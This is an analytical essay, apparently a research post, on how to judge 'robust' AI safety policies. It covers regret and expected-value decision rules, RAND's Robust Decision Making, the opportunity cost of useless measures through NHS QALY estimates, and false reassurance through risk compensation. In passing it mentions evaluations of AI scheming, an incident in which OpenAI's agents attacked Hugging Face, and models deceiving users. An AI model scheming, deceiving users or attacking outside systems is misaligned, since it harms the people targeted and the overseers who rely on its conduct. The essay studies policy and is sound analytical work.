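The methodological annex sets a lower bar than the summary. To be included, an option had to contribute meaningfully in "multiple" futures, so it could do nothing in one or two of the five and still qualify. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downside risks in particular scenarios, but did not reject it for that reason. An option could therefore pass even if some evaluators expected it to reverse.

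One of the twenty options is a plan to protect tax revenue if AI replaces large numbers of workers. CFG calls it critical in Takeoff and gives it "lower urgency" in Plateau, where automation stays limited and the tax base is fairly stable. That label is lenient, because in Plateau the plan would protect against something that doesn't happen. This may not matter much, since drawing up a plan takes few resources. The same leniency would be more worrying for the "CERN for AI" option, a jointly governed research institution with enough computing power to train advanced models. CFG thinks it would remain valuable in Plateau, but also insists that it has to be very large to achieve anything.

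CFG has no separate score for cost. It counts resource demands towards difficulty, along with technical complexity and the effort of coordination, so an expensive measure can get the same score as one that is cheap but hard to carry out. In places, the text does address the consequences of being wrong. It warns that governments could invest too much in public computing power as well as too little. It also recommends special zones with faster permits for data centres, partly because private companies would pay for the buildings and would build only if there were demand. The public would therefore lose little if the demand never came.

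None of the five scenarios tests the further assumption that Europe's governments will manage to agree on the options. The scenarios vary what happens to AI, and the evaluators scored the options one at a time. But CFG says the options depend on one another and warns governments against choosing among them, because partial adoption "doesn't deliver partial results". For example, the research institution needs computing power from the special zones. CFG also rates the political prospects of a unified capital market, one of its most urgent options, as low. If the options are as interdependent as CFG says, a failure to agree on a few could leave several others with little effect in all five futures.

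Mengesha uses "robustness" in a more demanding sense, to mean that policies and institutions continue to function when their underlying assumptions fail. A measure that collapses has stopped functioning, so it isn't robust by this definition, even if it does no harm.

| Source | What the measure has to do | Could it do nothing in one scenario and pass? | Is cost scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight First Amendment Institute, general criterion | Help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions fail | Yes | No |
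| Knight First Amendment Institute, "no regret" list | Help in every future | No | No |
| Asterisk | Seem sensible to both camps | Yes | No |
| CFG | Be valuable in several scenarios | Yes | Only as part of difficulty |
| Mengesha | Keep functioning if its assumptions fail | No | No |

### Four rules applied to one choice

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when the future is uncertain, and the invented example of measures A, B and C shows how much the choice of rule matters. Measure A scores 10 if the assumption holds and 0 if it fails, B scores 12 if it holds and −6 if it fails, and C scores 4 either way.

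Under the no-harm test, A and C pass and B fails. The test doesn't rank A against C. It also doesn't account for the size of any harm, so a measure that prevented a thousand units of harm in one scenario and caused one unit in the other would fail, while a measure that achieved nothing in either would pass.

The maximin rule is to choose the measure with the best worst case. The worst cases are 0 for A, −6 for B and 4 for C, so the choice is C. This rule counts A's collapse but gives no weight to the 10 units A averts if the assumption holds. Even if A averted 10,000 units, the choice would still be C. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, calls maximin decisions "often too conservative".

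Another rule uses regret, the gap in a given scenario between a measure's result and the best result available. If the assumption holds, the best result is B's 12, so A has a regret of 2 and C a regret of 8. If it fails, the best result is C's 4, so A has a regret of 4 and B a regret of 10. The minimax regret rule is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

| Measure | Regret if the assumption holds | Regret if the assumption fails | Largest regret |
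|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The choice is A, the measure that collapses. If the assumption fails, A does 4 units worse than the best alternative, which is less than the 8 units lost by choosing C if the assumption holds. So taking collapse seriously doesn't always mean avoiding measures that might collapse.

C also shows how much Narayanan and Kapoor's use of "no regret" differs from the technical one. C helps in every scenario, so it would qualify as a no-regret policy in their sense, but its largest regret is twice A's. In the technical sense, a no-regret measure would have to be the best available in every scenario, and none of the three is. Their phrase does make sense when measures don't compete for the same resources, because a government that has the resources for both A and C can adopt both and regret neither.

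The last of the four rules is expected value, which requires a probability, p, that the assumption holds. The average results are:

- A: 10p
- B: 12p − 6(1 − p), or 18p − 6
- C: 4

C has the highest average when p is below 0.4, A between 0.4 and 0.75, and B above 0.75. B is the only measure that fails the no-harm test, but it is the best choice for anyone who is fairly confident in the assumption and willing to accept the risk.

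When A collapses, it scores zero on the no-harm test, which compares it with doing nothing, but it has a regret of 4, because regret compares it with the best alternative.

Subtracting each measure's monetary cost is one way to repair the no-harm test, but it makes the test too strict. If each measure costs the equivalent of 1 unit, A scores −1 when it collapses, so it fails the test. So does any other measure that costs something and has no effect in some scenario. If each measure costs 5 units, even C loses 1 unit in both scenarios, and no measure passes. The test would then favour doing nothing, although A would bring a net gain of 5 units if the assumption held.

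The regret rule also has faults. It ignores probabilities, so anyone following it would choose A even if the assumption had only a 1 per cent chance of holding, in which case A would avert 0.1 units on average and C would avert 4. Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose a new measure, D, averts nothing if the assumption holds and 9 units if it fails. The best result when the assumption fails is now 9, so A's largest regret rises from 4 to 9, while C's is still 8. The choice switches from A to C, even though neither measure has changed and D is rejected because its largest regret is 12. Whoever lists the alternatives can therefore strongly influence the choice.

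### How planners use regret

Planners in other fields have used regret for years, usually with far more than two scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 versions of a climate-economic model from the published literature and works out candidate policies from them. The researchers test each policy in all the versions and rank the policies by their largest regret. They still use probabilities to average over the uncertain numbers within each version, and use regret only across versions, because they have no agreed probabilities for which version is right.

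The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, developed at the RAND Corporation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best plan. In this method, they start with a plan and run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions to find the conditions that distinguish the futures in which it succeeds from those in which it fails. Decision-makers can then change the plan and test it again.

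The analysts often compare plans by regret, because this tradition calls a plan robust if it performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures. They can set a limit and look for the plan whose regret stays below it in the most futures, rather than choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which would let one extreme future determine the choice. With a limit of 5 in the example above, A qualifies in both scenarios, and B and C in one each. With a limit of 3, each measure qualifies in one scenario, so the method doesn't favor any of them.

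RAND tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, in 200 possible futures. The agency judged the plan by a cost limit rather than by regret. The plan failed if the combined cost of carrying it out and of water shortages was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Lempert and colleagues traced the failures to a combination of three conditions: at least 10 per cent less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

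A plan that fails to deliver water does no damage of its own. These failures counted because someone had put a price on the missing water, and many would probably have gone unrecorded if the analysts had asked only whether the plan left anyone worse off than no plan. The agency could avoid most of them without changing the plan's near-term actions. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting if it grew too large, cut the number of failures to about 30. With extra recycling and storage, the number fell to 25.

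In another of RAND's cases, the result depended on assumptions about what would happen without the policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the scheme in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that this would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the scheme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this one and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. The scheme saved money if Congress would compensate the uninsured at almost any level above zero.

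Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to reject option A and choose option B. For the invented measures, they would have to believe that the assumption has more than a 0.75 chance of holding. To choose C over A, they would have to put that chance below 0.4. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities, because people who disagree about the chance don't always need to settle the argument. If their estimates are 0.45 and 0.7, they should both choose A. If their estimates are 0.1 and 0.9, the method only helps them see what they are arguing about.

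Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making for AI. The method would suit a field with so much disagreement about the future, but it needs a model that connects policies to results. Hydrologists know roughly how rain becomes groundwater, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how an audit requirement affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. Running a bad model thousands of times would not make up for this. For now, a more realistic aim is a table of rough scores for a few measures in a few scenarios, which would still provide more than most of the robustness claims described above.

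### The case for the no-harm test

The no-harm test that Narayanan and Kapoor chose is easy to use, because people only have to judge whether a measure would do harm, not how much. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as in size, and people need to know the direction to apply the test.

One argument for treating harm more strictly than waste is that harm may be permanent. A funder who wastes this year's budget will usually have another next year, and may have learned something. A government that lets a dangerous model spread, or lets three companies take control of an industry, may never be able to undo it. This is a good reason to give a measure like B extra scrutiny when its harm would be hard to reverse. But a collapse can be permanent too. If the catastrophe comes while the money is going to a measure that does nothing,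 the funder won't have another budget to spend on something better. And some harm is temporary. A badly designed reporting rule can waste companies' time for a year and then be repealed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is about legitimacy. They say the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control can reasonably object to a licence requirement based on that fear, but has less reason to object if the government funds defences against cyberattacks. A cost-benefit calculation can easily miss this difference, since nobody knows how to put a number on violating such a principle.

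Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a higher standard for measures that restrict people, but it gives no reason to be lenient about collapse. Suppose a licensing law protects nobody because the threat it was designed for doesn't exist. Developers still have to apply for licences, and some will be refused. The law restricts them with no benefit to justify it, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle, a restriction that collapses should count as harmful. The argument has little relevance to decisions that don't threaten anyone's freedom, such as a choice between two research grants.

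The no-harm test also helps people with very different beliefs act together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the camps to keep disagreeing, but still hope for consensus on their no-regret policies. Suppose one camp is certain that the assumption behind A and B holds, and the other is certain that it fails. The first camp wants B, which the second thinks is dangerous. Neither thinks A or C would do harm, so they can agree on either.

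The two camps lose different amounts by agreeing, though. If they settle on C, the believers give up 8 of the 12 units they think they could have had. If they settle on A, the believers give up only 2, but the sceptics give up all 4 of theirs and the whole budget goes to something they consider useless. Either agreement may be better than years of deadlock in which nothing gets funded. But the camps can't compare these losses if they know only that both measures are harmless.

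Whether a measure counts as harmless also depends on which scenarios people consider. Karnofsky's examples of safety work that might backfire include alignment research and protection against sabotage. Someone could imagine a scenario in which almost any measure does harm, so if every scenario counted, almost none would pass the test. People who use the test therefore leave out scenarios they find far-fetched. In doing so they implicitly judge probabilities, and those judgments are open to the same doubts that led Narayanan and Kapoor to reject numerical estimates.

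These arguments justify using the test to rule out measures whose harm would be permanent or would fall on people who reject the reasons for them, but not treating the measures that pass as equally good. If a funder rules out B because its harm could not be undone, the choice between A and C still depends on how likely the assumption is to hold and how much would be lost if either were the wrong choice. A's effect may also be worse than the zero assigned to it, since that figure leaves out side effects such as a false sense of security. The 4 units that C would have averted are easy to miss, because people in experiments often overlook what else their money could have bought.

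## Opportunity cost and why it goes uncounted

Health economists can estimate the harm done by spending money on something useless. A health service with a fixed budget can pay for a new treatment only by providing less of something else, so other patients go without care. If the new treatment doesn't work, those patients lose out and nobody benefits. Useless AI safety measures do the same kind of harm wherever resources are fixed, although the data for estimating it are much poorer.

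### The price of a useless treatment

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year of life in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half that quality counts as half. YHEC's *Net health benefit* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, sets out the calculation:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ k)

Here k is the amount of spending that produces one QALY elsewhere in the health service. Dividing the cost by k gives the number of QALYs that other patients lose.

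Suppose the National Health Service (NHS) in England spends £1 million on a treatment that has no effect. Doctors who followed the patients receiving it would find no harm, but other patients would lose care that the money could have funded. *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton et al., 2015) estimates that the NHS loses one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) elsewhere for every £12,936 of added cost (k). The treatment therefore has a net health benefit of about −77 QALYs (£1 million divided by £12,936).

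Nobody can identify the patients who lose those 77 years. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which drugs the NHS should pay for, but as *Developing a Value Framework* points out, it doesn't tell hospitals what to cut to fund them. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that the losses consist of more deaths from cancer and from circulatory, respiratory and digestive disease, and lower quality of life for people with neurological or mental illness. Claxton and colleagues hoped their estimate would make such patients "less abstract".

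The £12,936 figure is less exact than it looks. It comes from comparing spending and death rates across 152 local health bodies. Sicker areas tend to receive more money, so the researchers had to use statistical methods to isolate the effect of spending on health. They had death rates for only 11 of the 23 clinical areas and no direct data on QALYs, and they filled the gaps with assumptions. An earlier version of the work, with one assumption changed, gave £18,317.

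The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) argues that these assumptions make the estimate too low on balance. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, find several plausible sets of assumptions that would put k between £20,000 and £30,000. Towse works for the OHE, which gets funding from the drug industry's trade association, according to the declarations of interest in Claxton and colleagues' report. A higher k makes expensive drugs easier to justify. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, and Claxton and colleagues agree that the uncertainty is substantial. But they think their figure is more likely to be too high than too low, and two later estimates by overlapping teams start at £5,000.

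| Value of k | Where it comes from | QALYs lost per £1 million spent on a useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | Lowest of the later estimates | 200 |
| £12,936 | Claxton and colleagues | 77 |
| £15,000 | UK health department | 67 |
| £18,317 | Earlier version of Claxton and colleagues' work | 55 |
| £30,000 | Top of Zamora and Towse's range | 33 |

Every row shows a loss, so the dispute about k affects only its size. For a treatment that does some good, whether the health service should have bought it can also depend on k. In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimate that 183 drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. With k at £15,000, that money would have produced about 5 million QALYs in existing services, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million. With k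 at £20,000, the gain and the loss would be almost equal, and at £30,000 there would be a net gain of about 1.25 million QALYs.

So a funder with a fixed budget doesn't need a good estimate of k to know that a worthless measure does harm. Ignoring opportunity cost exaggerates the benefit of a measure that works, but it makes a collapsed measure look neutral when its net effect is negative.

NICE's limit, which people often confuse with k, is a political choice about how much to pay for a QALY. For most of its history, NICE has generally recommended drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. After a government decision, it now uses £25,000 to £35,000 for its technology appraisals, and the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers the power to set the figure. At the new upper limit, a drug costing £10 million would give its patients 286 QALYs, while the health department's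 value of k implies that other patients would lose 667.

The increase was part of a trade deal with the United States. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (July 2026), predict that the whole deal will cause about 229,000 excess deaths in England by 2036 if the NHS has to find the money within its existing budget. If the Treasury paid, the loss would fall on taxpayers or other public services instead of NHS patients.

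### What is scarce in AI safety

Nobody has estimated k for AI safety, because nobody can measure how much harm the average project averts. It is easier to calculate for the invented measures A, B and C. C averts 4 units of harm with the whole budget, so if A displaces C, k is a quarter of the budget. When A collapses, its net effect is −4, which matches its regret of 4.

Funders can't do that calculation in practice, but they can ask which resources a measure uses and whether anyone could get more of them. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* (Mayne) describes the field as a resource allocation problem in which there are too few researchers and funders receive more applications than they can pay for. Total spending is a poor guide to how bad the problem is, because a field can have plenty of money and still lack the people or access a particular project needs.

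Evaluators' time is the best-documented shortage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, and the developer limits how much they can use it. Larger tests also need more computing power, which many evaluators can't afford. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that much of this happens because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

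Under those conditions, a test that has stopped working takes time away from useful work, even if it is free to run. Axios describes benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on which the leading models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. Such a test rests on the assumption that the models will find its problems difficult, and it collapses when they don't. An evaluator who has five days with a model and spends two of them on such a test loses 40 per cent of the time available for finding out something useful.

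Replacing the test is expensive too, though here, at least, money would solve much of the problem. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built around serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

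Money does less to relieve the shortage of experienced researchers, who take years to train. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its three investigators had more material than they could read. A funder could double METR's budget tomorrow without doubling the number of people able to do that job. If one of these researchers spends a year on a measure that turns out to be worthless, the loss is the other work they would have done, which may be worth far more than their salary.

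Legislators' attention is scarce in a similar way. A legislature can take up only so many bills in a session, and the few members who understand AI can sponsor only some of those. A minor reporting rule that passes without debate takes up little of their time, whereas a contested licensing law can occupy the same people for a year or more. (A bill can also make people less willing to support somebody else's bill, but that is a different cost, since it changes their minds and doesn't just use up their time.)

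Other resources are plentiful, and a measure that uses only these can collapse without having displaced much. A large developer can publish a safety policy with staff it already employs, and one more copy of a published guideline costs nothing. Whether computing power is scarce depends on who needs it. Outside evaluators are short of it, while a developer may have idle machines between training runs.

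### When the loss is small

The health service calculation assumes that every pound would otherwise have bought care for somebody. If only a share, s, of a measure's cost would have gone to other useful work, the loss is s × cost ÷ k. Suppose a rich patient gives a hospital £1 million for the useless treatment and would otherwise have given it nothing. Other patients lose nothing. If the hospital also has to supply £100,000 worth of nurses' time, other patients lose about 8 QALYs, a tenth of what they would have lost if the NHS had spent the whole million.

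Much of the money in AI safety could be like that gift. A donor may care about only one project, or a government may set up a fund that can be spent only on testing. A grant isn't earmarked in this sense just because it is labeled "AI safety", since the funder could have given the money to another safety project. Even a project with earmarked funding has to hire people, and if it recruits an experienced evaluator who would otherwise have tested models elsewhere, the field loses that work.

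The loss also depends on what the measure displaces. Claxton and colleagues' k describes what the NHS actually gives up when its budget is tight, which isn't necessarily the best use of the money. A worthless AI safety project might displace another worthless project, in which case nothing is lost compared with what would have happened otherwise. Compared with the best available project, the loss is that project's entire potential benefit, whatever was displaced. A funder who controls the entire budget should compare against the best available project, since it could have chosen that one. Someone judging what difference a single grant made should compare against what would have happened without it.

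Budgets can also grow in response to the work they pay for. Mayne's essay arose from a dispute about evaluations of scheming, meaning AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals. UK government researchers had criticised some of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Mayne thinks evaluations help the field by listing possible threats and measuring how severe each one is, which directs researchers and money to where they will do the most good. An evaluation that exaggerates a threat therefore draws them away from more useful work.

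Some safety researchers reply that alarming demonstrations bring in so much new money and talent that a little misdirection hardly matters. Mayne accepts that the new resources probably outweigh the distortion, but he worries about the later effects. Funders and the public may stop believing the field, the new money tends to stay with the threat that attracted it, and poor measurements make it harder to tell whether anyone is making progress. All of this is plausible, but Mayne has no figures for either the benefits or the harms.

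### Experiments on forgotten alternatives

Even when resources are fixed, people often fail to think about what else those resources could do. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a DVD they wanted for $14.99. For half, the alternative was "not buy". For the rest, it was the equivalent option of keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. In the first group, 75 per cent would buy the DVD, compared with 55 per cent in the second. If the students had already been thinking about other uses for the money, the reminder should have made no difference.

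Frederick and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They paid 88 students $10 each and had them spend it on one of two real mugs, priced at $10 and $3.99. A note that the cheaper mug would leave $6.01 to spend on something else raised the proportion who chose it from 40 to 60 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance. In a choice between two stereos, the reminder still had an effect when some students first had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each. Only 13 per cent of the students who wrote lists without the reminder mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30 per cent of those who had it.

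Governments and charities spend other people's money, so a result about DVDs may not apply to them. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, ran experiments with 957 people, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants acted as policymakers deciding whether to invest in a public health programme. Those reminded that the money could fund other health programmes were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest. The reminder affected the experts as well as the public, according to *The psychology of opportunity costs* (2021), a summary of this research by the Swedish policy institute SNS.

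The same experiments did not reproduce the original finding about private purchases. When Persson and Tinghög looked for a reason, they found that younger participants neglected opportunity costs, as Frederick's students had, while older participants became more willing to buy after the reminder. The researchers hadn't planned to test the effect of age, so this explanation needs checking.

A later meta-analysis combined 39 experiments with 12,093 participants and found a real but small effect. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 0.22, and it fell to 0.16 without Frederick and colleagues' experiments, which had found much larger effects than the rest. There were also signs that experiments with weak or opposite results had gone unpublished. An effect of 0.16 would mean that a reminder cuts support for a programme from about 60 per cent to 53 per cent. The few studies of public policy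 found effects ranging from none to quite large. Almost all of the 39 experiments used hypothetical choices.

In *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues (2018) ran five large experiments and found no support for the idea that people who are short of money are better at considering opportunity costs because they have to make trade-offs all the time. By analogy, AI safety organisations with tight budgets may not notice displacement any more than rich ones do, though the experiments were about household spending and may not apply to organisations.

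The experiments also don't show whether reminding people that alternatives exist leads to better decisions. Someone who turns down a good health programme after the reminder may still have chosen badly, because the alternatives may be worse. A funder choosing between A and C still needs to know what C would achieve.

None of the participants was choosing between AI safety measures, so applying the explanation to AI policy is still an extrapolation. A researcher could easily test it by showing a few hundred officials and grant-makers the same proposal, telling half of them which other projects the money could pay for, and comparing how many in each group support it. The test should also include a version in which the proposal will probably do nothing, because neglecting opportunity cost would matter most in that case.

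### Blame, and who speaks for the alternative

People may also know about an opportunity cost but ignore it because nobody will blame them for doing so. Gustav Tinghög argues in the SNS summary that decision-makers choose whatever is most emotionally prominent and easiest to justify, so fear of making a mistake often drives public decisions. His example is patient safety, which seems to take priority over all other aims, while officials rarely discuss what else the money could do.

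Some experimental evidence supports the part about prominence. In one study of health care priorities, participants first said they were indifferent between a treatment with a lower health risk and another that cost less. When they later had to choose, members of the public picked the lower-risk treatment 92 per cent of the time, and experts 84 per cent. Participants gave cost less weight when choosing, which fits Tinghög's account, but the study didn't test whether fear of blame was the reason.

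People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to prevent the same harm. Psychologists call this omission bias and have found it in many experiments on moral judgment. If it applies to AI policy, an official who backs a measure that injures somebody will be blamed more than one who backs a useless measure while a better one goes unfunded, even if the second decision leads to more deaths.

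The fit isn't exact, because funding a worthless measure is also an act. The official has done something visible about AI risk, which may be a better defence than having done nothing. They have omitted the better measure, but most people will never hear about it. Apart from the distinction between acts and omissions, the two losses also differ in whether the victims know about them. Hugging Face knew it was a victim and could say so in public. The patients who lose 77 QALYs to a useless treatment don't know they have lost anything, and neither would the people a neglected safety project might have protected. Nobody has separated these explanations in experiments on AI policy.

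Advocates of a safety measure have little reason to mention its opportunity cost. An organisation funded by grants for one kind of evaluation gains nothing by pointing out that another kind might be more useful, and an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to say that the agreed test is a waste of the few days available. How much these incentives influence funding is conjecture. People usually work on the measure they already think is best, so sincere advocates would behave the same way.

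Voters are unlikely to correct the problem. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, an article from a New York University law journal, argues that they neglect the opportunity costs of government programmes in general because those costs are seldom stated. Health economics at least has people who make a career of stating them. In the dispute over k, Claxton and colleagues argue on behalf of patients they can't name, and critics, some of them with industry funding, look for errors in their calculations. A displaced AI safety project is often just an application that a funder turned down. The applicant may be the only person who remembers it, and everyone expects a rejected applicant to complain.

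## False reassurance

A safety measure that does nothing can still increase the risk it was meant to reduce, because people who believe it works may drop other precautions or start using a dangerous technology sooner. This harm is in addition to the opportunity cost, and it can occur even if the measure was free.

### The exposure model

A short formula separates what a measure does from how people respond to it. Let e be the measure's true effectiveness, meaning the share of harm it prevents if nobody changes their behaviour. Let x be the added exposure, meaning the proportion by which people increase their contact with the hazard because they feel protected. Together, the measure and the response multiply the original harm by:

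(1 − e)(1 + x)

Suppose a measure prevents half the harm from a hazard, and people respond by exposing themselves to 30 per cent more of it. Harm is then 0.5 × 1.3, or 0.65, of what it would be without the measure, so it falls by 35 per cent instead of 50. If the measure collapses and prevents no harm, but nobody notices, people still take the extra exposure, and harm is 30 per cent higher than it would be without the measure.

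The measure breaks even when x = e/(1 − e).

| True effectiveness (e) | Added exposure that cancels the benefit (x) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 900% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 0% |

A measure that prevents 90 per cent of the harm still helps as long as people's exposure grows less than tenfold. If the measure collapses and prevents nothing, any exposure people add because of it makes things worse than if the measure had never existed.

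Measure A in the earlier example scored zero when its assumption failed. If people have relied on A, its score should be below zero, and it should fail the no-harm test. But whoever applies the test has to remember to count people's responses to A, and nothing about A itself would draw attention to them.

The model includes only harm, not the benefits people usually get from extra exposure, such as a faster journey or an earlier medical discovery. If people have judged the risk correctly, those benefits may be worth the added risk. In the model, harm is also proportional to exposure, which suits accidents and fraud better than a single catastrophe.

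### Problems that leaders can see

Holden Karnofsky raised this possibility in his interview with 80,000 Hours, using alignment research as an example. The research could work well and still make people think the problem is closer to solved than it is, so they move on to other things. It could also make developers more confident that they can control their AI systems, and so more willing to press ahead. He did not say how likely either outcome was.

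Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued in November 2025 that work on highly legible safety problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe and may even do harm. His post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, is excerpted in the online compilation *Quotes*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that such a problem remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy before these are solved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

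Suppose, for example, that leaders will deploy an AI system once researchers solve a visible problem. Researchers solve it in 2032, but they don't solve a hidden problem until 2033, so the hidden problem could cause a disaster during the year in between. If extra funding solves the visible problem in 2029 and the hidden one is still solved in 2033, leaders deploy three years earlier and the dangerous period lasts four years. The solution to the visible problem works perfectly in both cases, and the leaders' only mistake is thinking that it was the last obstacle.

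The argument depends on whether leaders would have waited. If so, the visible problem was never going to hurt anyone, and solving it early only brings forward the danger from the hidden one, along with the benefits of AI. If they would have deployed in 2029 anyway, solving the visible problem prevents harm without changing when they deploy. In most real cases, leaders would probably wait for a while but not indefinitely.

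In those cases, the benefit of solving the visible problem depends on its share of the danger that people would actually have faced. If it accounts for half, solving it is worthwhile unless exposure doubles. If it accounts for a tenth, an 11 per cent increase in exposure is enough to cancel the benefit. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger if most of the danger comes from problems leaders can't see than if leaders have already noticed the main ones. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call a project good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary judgment.

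### Would leaders have waited?

Competition may force developers to deploy even if a visible problem has no solution. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who fully shares the safety researcher's concerns but can't stop because a less responsible competitor is a year behind. The researcher helps by finding techniques that provide more safety for each unit of usefulness the developer gives up. These techniques add almost no exposure to risk, because the developer was going to deploy anyway.

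People take large risks when they are racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the maximum private risk was at its highest setting, 0.9. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Companies may not behave like participants in a game, but the result makes it harder to assume that a visible danger will stop a race. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a theoretical model with a similar result. As more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety.

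Other evidence suggests that visible danger does slow developers down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If that is right, research that makes the risk look low could start a race that fear had prevented. OpenAI also slowed some of its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so competition presumably left it some choice.

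The reply from competition therefore weakens Dai's argument but doesn't refute it. The reply is strongest when a developer has a close rival and the problem is alarming but uncertain, and weakest when the developer has a comfortable lead and its model has just done something terrible in public.

Another reply is that many problems fall somewhere between those leaders can see and those they can't. They are half-understood, and trying to solve one is often the best way to find out what it consists of. A researcher who tries to stop a model from deceiving its users may discover that nobody can tell when it is deceiving them, which gives leaders a new reason to wait. Work on today's models may also build knowledge researchers need for problems nobody can yet state clearly.

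Dai can accept much of this, since he thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. The remaining disagreement is about which projects make hidden problems visible. Even excellent research probably doesn't if it ends with a well-publicised fix for a familiar fault.

### When safety gains become speed

Even if everyone judges the risk correctly, better safety technology may not produce safer AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this problem by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In its hypothetical example, a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems at little cost. Every company learns about it, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

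The reason is a trade-off between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, and it gets a larger reward if it avoids disaster. The breakthrough makes a system with a given level of performance safer, but it also makes higher levels of performance more attractive. Companies may therefore use the safety gain to outdo their rivals. Taking more risk when an activity becomes safer is called risk compensation.

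A much simpler model than Trager's, with a single developer, is enough to show how this works. Suppose each unit of performance adds a fixed amount, k, to the chance of disaster, and the developer maximises performance multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The best choice of performance is then 1/(2k), and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent whatever the value of k. Suppose also that current technology can't exceed a performance of 8.

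| Risk per unit of performance (k) | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50% |
| 8% | 6.25 | 50% |
| 5% | 8 (the limit) | 40% |
| 2.5% | 8 (the limit) | 20% |

The first improvement, from 10 to 8 per cent, does not reduce the risk, because the developer turns all of it into performance. Once the developer reaches the performance limit, further safety research does reduce the risk. Trager's model also has such a limit, and Modeling Cooperation concludes from it that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Companies that are somewhat cautious have more room to become reckless.

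In Trager's model, a safety improvement can increase the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice. That reassurance applies only to real improvements. Suppose the developer in the table believes a new technique has cut the risk per unit from 10 to 5 per cent, but the technique does nothing. The developer raises performance from 5 to 8, so the true chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. In the exposure model, x is 0.6 and e is zero.

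People arguing about whether safety work backfires can easily overlook the difference between real and imagined improvements. When a measure really does reduce a danger, people may respond by taking more risks, but this risk compensation usually only reduces the benefit or at worst cancels it. When the improvement is imaginary, there is no benefit to offset the extra risks people take.

### Seat belts, helmets and masks

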